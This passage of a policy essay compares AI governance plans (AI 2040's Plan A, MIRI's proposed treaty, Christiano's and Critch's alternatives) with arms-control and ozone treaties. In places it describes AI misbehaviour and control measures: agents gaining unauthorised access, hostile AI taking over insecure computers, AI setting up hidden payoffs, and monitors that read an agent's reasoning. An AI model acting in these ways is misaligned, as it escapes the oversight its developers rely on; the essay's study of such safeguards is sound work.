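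Plan A's timetable includes a pause based on ability. The unsigned summary describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a halt mid-decade, when models are as capable as human geniuses, so that alignment research can catch up. Companies then deploy millions of these systems. To stop at the right level, governments would need tests that recognise a genius-level model and a way to tell whether the next training run would overshoot. MIRI's authors count FLOP instead because they think nobody can make that prediction. The pause may need more new science than any other clause in Plan A.

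The deal also requires "total research transparency". Developers would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their most advanced training centres, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of the same interview. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Publication needs no invention, and it would let outsiders look for dangerous practices. The deal would also allow companies in several countries to reach similar levels of ability, so that none pulled far ahead.

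MIRI's treaty would ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, a critic argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm that could make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the authors replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims, but was open to harsher rules if they had political support. Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, each could use it in secret. Plan A does try to slow the improvement of algorithms, so that most progress comes from computing power.

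Plan A also depends on an alignment research programme whose results nobody can specify in advance. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, another online discussion, one author agreed that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to be trusted with the work that follows. The plan mostly relies on many people making progress during years of access to roughly human-level AI.

### The longer delay in Plan S

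*AI 2040* also sketches an alternative, Plan S, in much less detail. One commenter on the announcement described a version of it as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. An author replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A third option, which another commenter called Plan A*, would severely restrict the supply of chips while allowing algorithms to improve, and might gain 15 to 30 years.

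The disagreement is partly about what people would do with the extra time. A supporter of the longer delay wanted to use that time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author doubted that a whole population could become much more intelligent within 30 years, or even 60, and thought enhanced people might build dangerous AI faster. On the supporter's account, even a very long delay would be most valuable if somebody invented something during it.

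### Why a simple idea takes so many pages

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, called Plan A "an old and simple idea" in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Another reader, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, described it as "basically just an arms control deal" and worried that many people would never read the original because it was so long. Both descriptions are fair, because the core of the plan is that two countries agree to slow down and let each other check. Most of the remaining pages cover how public demand for a deal might grow and how governments could quickly put together a crude one, then make it reliable.

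The argument for MIRI's proposed treaty takes up 16 pages of the conference proceedings. The full version, which adds the treaty text, a commentary on each article and the plan for finding chips, runs to more than 50. Much of the added text is meant to prevent cheating. For example, a rule against large unmonitored clusters has to define a cluster. If the definition covered only chips in the same building, a company could spread its chips over ten buildings and connect them with fast cables. The draft counts chips as one cluster if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. A network engineer can judge whether that number is right without having an opinion on the rest of the treaty.

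In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic reviewer expects the real world to be less "human-understandable" than the scenario's. This prediction may well be right, but it is about events and does not make the plan itself harder to follow.

### How MIRI came to propose a legible plan

MIRI published Yudkowsky's argument that people could not understand a world-saving plan, and its researchers have now written one that people can read. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that Yudkowsky did not apply his argument to every plan. In point 30 of *AGI Ruin*, he exempted anything people "can go do right now". In point 4, he wrote that a severe halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth would lift the time limit. MIRI's treaty is meant to meet that condition. It would limit computing power and ban both better AI chips and research that improves algorithms. It might still fall short,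 since Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban.

The treaty is exempt if "can" refers only to what governments know how to do, not to what is politically possible, because Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. But failing to agree on the treaty would not make it hard to understand.

Yudkowsky could answer that the treaty would not save the world, because it only buys time. That is fair, and the final step may still be too complex for people to understand. But his argument then does not apply to the treaty, which is the step MIRI now wants governments to take first.

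MIRI's change of strategy may owe more to its view of AI than to its view of politics. In 2017 it thought the most likely way out of the danger was an early AGI with limited abilities, which would help people develop protective technology. Scher and colleagues now reject a closely related idea, that early AGIs could quickly solve alignment for their makers. They argue that such systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and call relying on them an "irresponsible gamble". If people cannot safely get protective technology from an AI, an agreement becomes more attractive even if the chance of reaching one has not improved.

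### What "everyone agrees" leaves out

A critic could say that the words "the parties agree" leave out the hard part of the treaty, much as "burn all GPUs" leaves out the engineering. A treaty can list every inspection and deadline without including a way to get two rival governments to sign.

Friedman objects to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He accepts that the United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits or who inspects buildings linked to the military. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which Friedman thinks are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

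Scher and colleagues admit that their own treaty would give up the American lead in AI. They expect leaders to accept this loss once they understand the risk, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade them. But a leader who accepted that figure might still refuse to sign for fear that the other side would cheat. The treaty's inspections are meant to address this fear, but the veto over inspections would weaken them where they mattered most, and no inspection can settle which side should have the advantage.

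China's government may not want the superintelligence that the treaty forbids. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a US House committee, said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to achieve AGI. If so, they would lose less by giving up superintelligence, but they might also see less reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centres to prevent it.

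Friedman's objection is strong against the view that a readable plan is nearly finished. Nobody has a reliable way to make rivals agree, so saying that only a decision is missing understates the difficulty. But the objection does not show that people can't understand the plan. Negotiators can list the disputed points and propose terms for each, and outsiders can understand why the talks are stuck. Someone might invent a clever formula for sharing the gains, but governments would normally want to understand it before they signed.

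### The state of US–China talks

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to talk about AI, but the terms they have announced would not limit it. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to begin talks between their governments on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, TAG24 reported.

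After another summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted official statements in which the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The American name could mislead readers of MIRI's treaty, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

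The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought the United States was ahead, but that China was close enough to believe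 it could catch up.

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of the technology.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could approach their proposed treaty in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would set up a secure line between their officials, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate the ban on large training runs in the third.

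## The view that no single powerful plan is needed

MIRI's treaty and Yudkowsky's GPU-burning machines would both have to be strong enough to stop every dangerous project. Some AI researchers reject that requirement because they think many smaller steps by different people could reduce the danger, with no single step being decisive. If they are right, no single plan needs the kind of power that Yudkowsky thinks would make it too complex for people to understand.

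### Christiano's alternative to a decisive act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that the idea of a pivotal act with AI "seems misguided". He thinks well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger from hostile ones by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if friendly systems had already repaired most of the world's insecure software, a hostile AI would find fewer computers to take over. Each repair would help a little, and the person approving it would need to understand only that repair.

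Christiano's case depends on useful AI arriving before AI that can overpower humanity. He expects AI to suggest research ideas and find problems with them well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks AI that can double that pace could also greatly speed up work on alignment. In his view, Yudkowsky imagines that the world will still be much like today's when an AI that can design microscopic machines appears. Christiano expects that by then, slightly weaker systems will have transformed research or killed people in some less exotic way. He concedes that AI may fail to solve alignment, just as people have.

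Christiano also suspects that the first AI systems to transform the world will do so more because they are fast and cheap than because they have superhuman understanding. Much of their help would then be extra labour rather than new science.

He thinks the search for pivotal acts also gives AI companies bad ideas. A company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order. Existing states would see such a company as a threat to their survival, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

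Christiano doubts that a world must have the sort of plan Yudkowsky is looking for to survive. But he agrees that if the alignment problem proved severe and emerged quickly, people would be better off with a clearer plan made further in advance.

### Critch's pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term *pivotal outcome* for the large change of course he thinks humanity needs, and separates it from the way people bring it about. He calls the method a *pivotal act* if one institution imposes the change, and a *pivotal process* if several states and companies each bring about part of it.

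His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. A company that built all this alone would carry out a pivotal act. If some countries designed the devices, others manufactured them, and each country installed them on its own territory, the same network would result from a pivotal process.

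Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts, and takes it as a reason to discourage anyone from attempting a pivotal act alone. A company that planned to burn its rivals' GPUs would frighten them into trying to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might fear that one of them would leave with the AI and use it against the company. A process could instead change the world piece by piece and would cause less alarm. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage to coordinate in the way this requires.

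Replying to the post, Yudkowsky said that proposals like this sound less frightening when they are vague. He asked how the people running the pulse devices would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Critch had already said that his example needed far more detail and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work. Critch's distinction shows that a powerful outcome does not have to come from one powerful actor, but he has not identified a process that would end the acute risk period.

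A commenter called Rob B worried that extra steps and actors would hide the part of a plan that its success depends on, making its flaws harder to spot. He also expected delays that careful developers would not have time for. He was happy for people to discuss processes, but put the chance that one would save humanity at about 2 to 5 per cent. An opponent gave planned pivotal acts roughly the same chance, and complained that the definition of a pivotal act excludes small shifts that might add up.

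Small shifts can add up to a large one and still leave some developers unaffected. Suppose that each year a fifth of the developers who still ignore safety begin to take it seriously. About a third of the original group would still be ignoring it after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and about a tenth after ten. If one careless developer is enough to destroy the world, that improvement may only postpone the disaster. Christiano's approach would have to make the world secure enough to withstand any AI that the remaining careless developers build.

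### The DeepMind team's ratings

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated the points of *AGI Ruin*, and includes their comments on many of them. The members spoke for themselves, not for the company. They disagreed with four points most, including the claim that a pivotal act is necessary (point 6). They thought someone had to end the acute risk period, but they did not think a few people had to do it in one unilateral move. One member thought "an understandable human-timescale strategy" would probably be enough. Another expected most of the world to oppose the few people who wanted to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and thought the task was to help that majority restrain them.

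The team was split on point 7, where Yudkowsky denies that pivotal weak acts exist. Some agreed only if a pivotal act meant a single dramatic move, or if it had to prevent every other AGI from being created. One member disagreed because engineers might find a solution that did not need a highly capable general-purpose agent.

Members were also split on point 30, that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. Of the two who explained their disagreement, one thought checking a solution was easier than producing it, and the other rejected the assumption that a pivotal act was needed. Yet point 28, that a powerful AI considers options people cannot foresee, was among the claims the team agreed with most, so some members evidently thought people might be able to judge a plan they could not have predicted. In response to point 29, one member suggested that people could evaluate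 an AI's reasoning even when they could not directly evaluate the consequences of its output.

The team listed the questions behind its sharpest disagreements, and two bear directly on whether a plan must be too complex for people to understand. One was how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world. The other was whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

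The survey covered only eight people at one company, and some of them rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's full text. Respondents often agreed with a statement but doubted that it made disaster much more likely, so the middling ratings are hard to interpret. About a year later, nobody had rerun the survey, but the person who ran it guessed that the ratings still held or had shifted towards disagreement. That person was also somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation.

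### Shah's step-by-step approach

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI alignment and safety, described a strategy close to Christiano's in an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026. He stressed that the opinions were his own. His team usually looks for problems that might arise between three months and five years ahead. If it were not ready for them, the possible responses would include slowing down, pausing development and talking to governments. He said it would be "sheer hubris" to think anyone had already worked out every problem superintelligence might bring.

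Shah wants researchers to check whether each next step in scaling up AI is safe. He thought the next step was still safe, but that a later one might not be. He believes the main obstacle to a worldwide pause is disagreement about whether AI would take over, so good evidence that it would could make a pause possible. His approach would make the demonstrations of danger that Christiano hoped for a regular part of AI development. But Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, which makes it easier for him to accept a strategy that does not extend to superintelligence.

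Many of the precautions Shah describes are easy to understand. An AI agent working inside the company would have its own identity and would have to justify each permission it requested. Another system would read its written reasoning and refer anything highly suspicious to a person. Shah's rough median guess was that written reasoning would remain useful for monitoring for another four or five years.

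### When understandable steps have an unforeseen sum

Someone can understand every step in a process and still fail to foresee what the steps will do together. For example, Google's Gemini model, which Shah works on, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking several languages. He said that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, has unanticipated "random downstream knock-on effects" on others. A hundred requirements form 4,950 pairs, and a change that helps one member of a pair may harm the other. Engineers can test a new version of Gemini before they release it, but nobody can test a combination of twenty countries' AI policies before it takes effect.

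Critch's immune system could go wrong in the same way. In the comments on his post, an engineer sketched a detector made of familiar parts. A group of computers would inspect internet traffic, send encrypted alerts to a central machine disconnected from the wider network, and send regular signals to show they were still working. A person would review each alert before the system acted. The engineer suspected that the pulse devices would be missiles with small warheads. A false alarm could then lead an American system to fire a missile at a data centre in China. The people who built the detector and the people who built the missiles could each fully understand their own work without noticing that together they had created a new way to start a war.

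Shah's team has tested a training method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) that keeps each of an AI's steps within what an overseer can understand. Developers often reward an AI for how a whole task turns out, so it can learn a series of moves whose purpose nobody recognises. Under MONA, the overseer rewards each step for how useful they expect it to be, without waiting to see the result. The AI therefore gains nothing by setting up a later payoff that the overseer doesn't foresee.

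MONA also discourages brilliant steps that the overseer does not understand. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that human graders would have marked down some of the best moves of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Shah agreed that preventing this kind of cheating means giving up some performance, though the AI could recover part of it by explaining its plans. This supports a limited version of Yudkowsky's claim, because restricting an AI to steps people understand can make it less capable. It does not show that the restricted AI would be too weak to end the acute risk period. MONA also applies only to the system being trained, so it would not help the detector's builders foresee what the missile builders were doing.

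A gradual process at least lets people see what the early steps have done before they take the later ones. For instance, if a safety rule drove developers to countries without one, governments could change the rule or negotiate with those countries.

### How much time the approach needs

Governments can correct a step only if its effects appear while they still have the power to respond. Christiano thought AI would probably take years to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, but he saw "a real chance" that it would take months. If one developer got far ahead in that time, rivals and governments might be unable to respond. Another commenter on Critch's post argued that a pivotal process would have to come before any developer had an AI capable of a pivotal act. Once a developer had such an AI, it would ask the AI which course to take, and the developer's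 earlier opinion of pivotal acts would hardly matter.

Fast AI progress would probably cause more trouble for governments, whose rules might lag behind new systems, than for alignment researchers. Shah expects that an AI able to speed up research on making AI more capable could also speed up alignment research, because the two involve similar work. Companies would still have to devote enough computing power to alignment. He is less confident that AI could speed up governance, which needs different skills and depends on officials who may not want to use AI for it.

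Shah expects AI to keep improving smoothly as developers add computing power and research labour. Change could still be sudden, because AI that did the work of many researchers could compress years of progress into a much shorter time. But he expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient. Wiblin, summarising the interview, wrote that this implied "years, not months" between the first automation of AI research and a full intelligence explosion.

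The available measurements show fast progress but no sudden leap. Shah worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine many tests into one measure of AI ability, which showed steady progress from 2020 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found, from data to December 2025, that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of about 15. A gradual approach therefore still seemed possible in autumn 2026, though with less time between steps than at the pace before 2024. The best score does not show how far the leading developer is ahead of the others, and a company could pull ahead with a model it had not yet released for testing.

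## How treaties change what states do, and where they fail

Governments often leave a shared problem alone because each would bear the full burden of acting but get only part of the benefit. A treaty can change this by changing what each government expects the others to do and what it would lose by staying out. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that treaties are meant to restructure incentives so that states gain by cooperating. He thinks a few succeed, but most don't change states' behaviour much.

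### An agreement among ten countries

Suppose ten countries have an agreement. Each country that complies loses 3 and gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. Complying therefore leaves a country 2 worse off however many others comply, because it receives the benefits of their efforts either way. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 3, and ends up 7 better off than if none had. But a country would do better still, gaining 9, if it didn't comply and the other nine did.

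If the treaty adds a clause that members trade only with members, outsiders can trade only with one another. Each trading partner is worth 0.5. If *k* other countries are already inside, a country that joins gets 0.5*k* from trade and loses 2 by complying, while a country that stays out gets 0.5(9 − *k*) from trade. Joining is better when 0.5*k* − 2 is greater than 0.5(9 − *k*), or when *k* is greater than 6.5.

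| Other countries inside | Joining is worth | Staying out is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4.5 | Stay out |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | Stay out |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1 | Join |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0 | Join |

The clause makes joining worthwhile for a country only once at least seven others have joined. An agreement with exactly seven members is still fragile, because each member has only six partners and would do better to leave. With six or fewer members, it unravels. With eight, it holds, and the last two countries have good reason to join. The same ten countries could therefore all end up inside or all outside under the same rules.

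Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for this tipping point. It is half the number of other countries, plus the gain from not complying divided by twice the value of a trading partner. Here that is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. Because the tipping point is above half, a country that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out will find it safer to stay out. The clause also works only if trade is valuable enough. If each partner were worth only 0.2, all nine together would be worth 1.8, and no country would give up 2 to keep them.

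Negotiators can make joining early less risky by specifying that the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty in the example required eight ratifications, a government could sign first without having to comply almost alone.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for small sums. In the harder version of the game, a player earned 14 tokens for contributing to the common good and 13 for holding back if the other four contributed. If nobody else contributed, the player earned 2 tokens for contributing and 9 for holding back. When any one player could impose these rules on the group, all 20 groups tried them, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In another 20 groups, the rules applied only if four of the five players voted for them, and those who voted for them then had to contribute.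 Three-quarters of these groups adopted the rules and succeeded.

The players all faced identical payoffs, which countries never do, so the success rates are weak evidence about real negotiations. But every student had correctly answered questions about the rules before playing, so the groups that failed understood the game and still could not rely on one another.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind, the Montreal Protocol, protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone there. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

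The central rule of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a timetable for cutting the use of CFCs. The original version required industrialised countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, but governments soon tightened it. The amended timetable limited each country's use of the main CFCs to its 1986 level, then to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that the members agree are essential. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer, and factories could go on making some CFCs for these countries' basic needs until 2010. Members can tighten the timetable by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the result binds all members.

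The treaty also contains a version of the trade clause in the example. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993, exports to them. The bans later extended to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it was obeying the limits anyway.

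A country's "consumption" under the treaty is its production plus imports, minus exports. If it makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30, its consumption is 80 tonnes. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If 20 of those 30 tonnes had gone to such countries, its consumption would have been 100 tonnes, and it would have used up more of its allowance.

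Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the trade restriction was the main reason countries joined the treaty and complied with it. Governments inside the treaty worried that production would move abroad, so they had an interest in carrying out the threat to restrict trade. Other governments believed they would, and according to Barrett they never had to. It also helped that, from 1990, rich countries paid developing countries the agreed extra costs of complying. They had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009). He argues that with these payments developing countries lost nothing by joining, and the trade threat meant they would be worse off if they refused.

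Membership grew from 24 countries in 1987 to 163 a decade later, by the OECD's count. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. In January 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned ozone-depleting substances. The trade clause was only part of the reason, and the ten-country example exaggerates how hard the problem was. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that for most countries the expected benefits of acting outweighed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act even alone. If complying in the example cost 0.8 instead of 3, every country would comply without a treaty.

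Sunstein (2007) notes that no nation could make significant progress on ozone depletion alone, especially in the long run, so the countries that wanted to act needed the others. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 analysis by Wagner, which found that adoption by some countries led others to adopt because of the trade restriction. This supports the tipping account, but it does not show how many countries would have joined without the restriction.

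### The simple rule and the difficult chemistry

A minister could understand the main rule of the Montreal Protocol in a minute. Countries must stop making chemicals that destroy ozone, and must not trade them with countries that refuse to stop. Carrying out the rule took a lot of technical work. Chemists had to estimate how much ozone each substance destroyed, because the treaty multiplies each tonne by that figure when calculating a country's total. Engineers had to find other ways to cool food, blow foam and put out fires, and then make them cheap enough to replace equipment worldwide.

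The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol did not have to know how the phase-out would turn out, because governments could set new deadlines later. They did so on the advice of a panel of specialists from industry, standards bodies and regulators, who told them which substitutes were ready. Policy Exchange describes how this encouraged invention, because a company that found a good substitute could expect governments to phase out the old chemical and create a market for the new one. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they were losing.

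Some early substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, also damage the ozone layer, though less, and now have phase-out dates too. Hydrofluorocarbons, which came later, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment limits them as well. People could understand why a ban would make companies look for substitutes without foreseeing every substitute.

This counts against the idea that a plan must be opaque if it depends on things nobody yet knows. A plan can say clearly what people have to find out, leave the work to specialists and let others check each result. But the negotiators were also lucky in the kind of knowledge they needed. Policy Exchange says that incremental innovation was enough to deal with ozone depletion, but that fundamentally addressing climate change will take breakthrough technologies. If a treaty set a deadline for a breakthrough, the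 deadline might pass without one.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a rule at least as short as Montreal's. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its founding members.

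At about the same time, the Soviet government was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union had signed the ban.

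Soviet scientists understood what the convention prohibited, but the other members had no reliable way to see whether the Soviet Union was obeying it. The convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because whether work is banned depends partly on its purpose, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can look much like one that grows them for a weapon. A laboratory can also destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive.

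Inspectors can sometimes find other evidence. UN inspectors began work in Iraq in 1991, but Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme only in 1995, after the inspectors discovered that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could plausibly use. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. Many wanted to adopt the draft, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and military secrets.

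CFCs were much easier to monitor. Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production, imports and exports every year, and the treaty later required them to license imports and exports, so investigators have records to compare. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the atmosphere, which provides a check that no government controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The illegal producers had escaped notice for several years, but measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. By 2019 emissions had fallen again.

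Secrecy would also defeat the trade clause in the ten-country example. Suppose all ten countries have joined and one considers cheating in secret. It would save 2 by not complying, but if the others found out and expelled it, it would lose nine trading partners worth 4.5 in all. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 44 per cent. Wording the rule more clearly would not change that figure. Only a bigger penalty, a smaller gain from cheating or better detection would deter cheating.

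Members of a treaty can also detect a violation and do nothing about it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, which published their totals. Canada agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but Barrett found that in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target. The treaty relied on countries to penalise themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty.

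### What an AI treaty could borrow

An agreement on AI would need fewer countries than the Montreal Protocol, at least at first. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that agreements among a few countries can bring large gains, while those among a great many last only when the gains from cooperating are small. Its example of success is a four-country treaty on North Pacific fur seals. Montreal is an exception, and Barrett would credit its trade clause and payments. MIRI and the AI Futures Project each propose an AI agreement that starts with the United States and China, which lead in building the most advanced systems.

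A deal between two countries has to depend on what each can do to the other, since it has no large group of members to draw in outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade deals are comparatively easy to sustain because trade is between pairs of countries, and each can answer the other's cheating in kind. The United States and China could enforce an AI deal the same way, since either could resume its own large projects if the other broke the deal. But this works only if the victim learns of the cheating in time. If one country secretly built an AI strong enough to disable its rival's computers, the rival would have no chance to retaliate.

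The gain from cheating is the hardest feature to compare, because it depends on what leaders believe about AI. A company that secretly made CFCs saved some money on foam, but a government that expects secret AI work to give it lasting military superiority would have a far stronger reason to cheat. If the gain in the ten-country example rose from 2 to 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed 89 per cent to deter cheating. If the gain rose above 4.5, even certain detection followed by expulsion would not deter it.

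A government that believes superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else has little to gain from building it in secret. It would want a ban even if nobody offered it anything in return, though it might still cheat on smaller points, such as the size of a permitted data centre. It would worry that a less frightened rival might cheat. Barrett writes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that countries hold back from cutting emissions partly because they want to free ride and partly because they lack assurance that others will cut theirs. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger would reduce the temptation to cheat on AI, but each would still need assurance that the other was convinced.

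An AI treaty could also survive far fewer missed violations than the Montreal Protocol, which withstood several years of illegal CFC-11 production. If one country goes on producing 1 per cent of the world's CFCs, it does roughly 1 per cent of the damage, and the ozone layer can still recover. But if one uncontrolled AI project could kill everyone, a treaty that stopped 99 projects out of 100 might fail completely.

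A large AI data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but it is harder to tell what happens inside. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, much as a tank of bacteria can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. MIRI's proposed ban on research would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention even more closely, because a forbidden idea would leave no trace like that of CFC-11 in the air until somebody used it. Most of what governments could verify under an AI treaty therefore depends on whether they can track the chips.

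Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol because people wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. Hospitals that want better diagnosis could likewise use a specialised medical system instead of a general superintelligence. The MIRI agreement would allow such systems, so governments would not have to give up every benefit of AI. An advantage over rivals is much harder to replace. A safe medical system does not help a commander who wants a more capable AI than his rival's, and if both sides received the same safe military system, neither would gain the advantage it wanted. A treaty would have to persuade both sides to forgo that advantage.

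## How control of a scarce input gives power, and how it erodes

A government that controls something other countries need can restrain them without their consent by ordering its own companies to stop selling it, whereas a treaty can restrain only the countries that accept it. The order may be a sentence long, yet it affects everyone who depends on those companies.

Control of an input gives the most power when many users depend on it, few suppliers make it, and users would need years to replace it. Suppose a manufacturer loses $10 million for every month it goes without a part. It has three months' supply and would need 24 months to develop a substitute. If the only supplier cuts it off, it goes without the part for 21 months and loses $210 million. If it could develop the substitute in four months, it would lose only $10 million, and the supplier would have little power over it.

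The same figures show how a chokepoint weakens. Suppose the manufacturer could develop the substitute in advance for $50 million. That is worth doing if the chance of a cutoff is above 50 ÷ 210, or about 24 per cent. A manager who has never seen the supplier refuse a customer might put the chance at 5 per cent and do nothing. After one cutoff, even one aimed at another company, she might put it at 50 per cent and start work. Once the substitute is ready, the supplier has lost most of its power over her company and may also have lost its business.

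### Watching a network and cutting people off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* why chokepoints are common in a global economy. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also deny others access to the network, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

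Banks around the world arrange payments through SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European Union sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its exports.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT, the financial messaging network, with the internet, where the United States could make American companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off. With SWIFT, the United States could do both, but only as long as its allies agreed.

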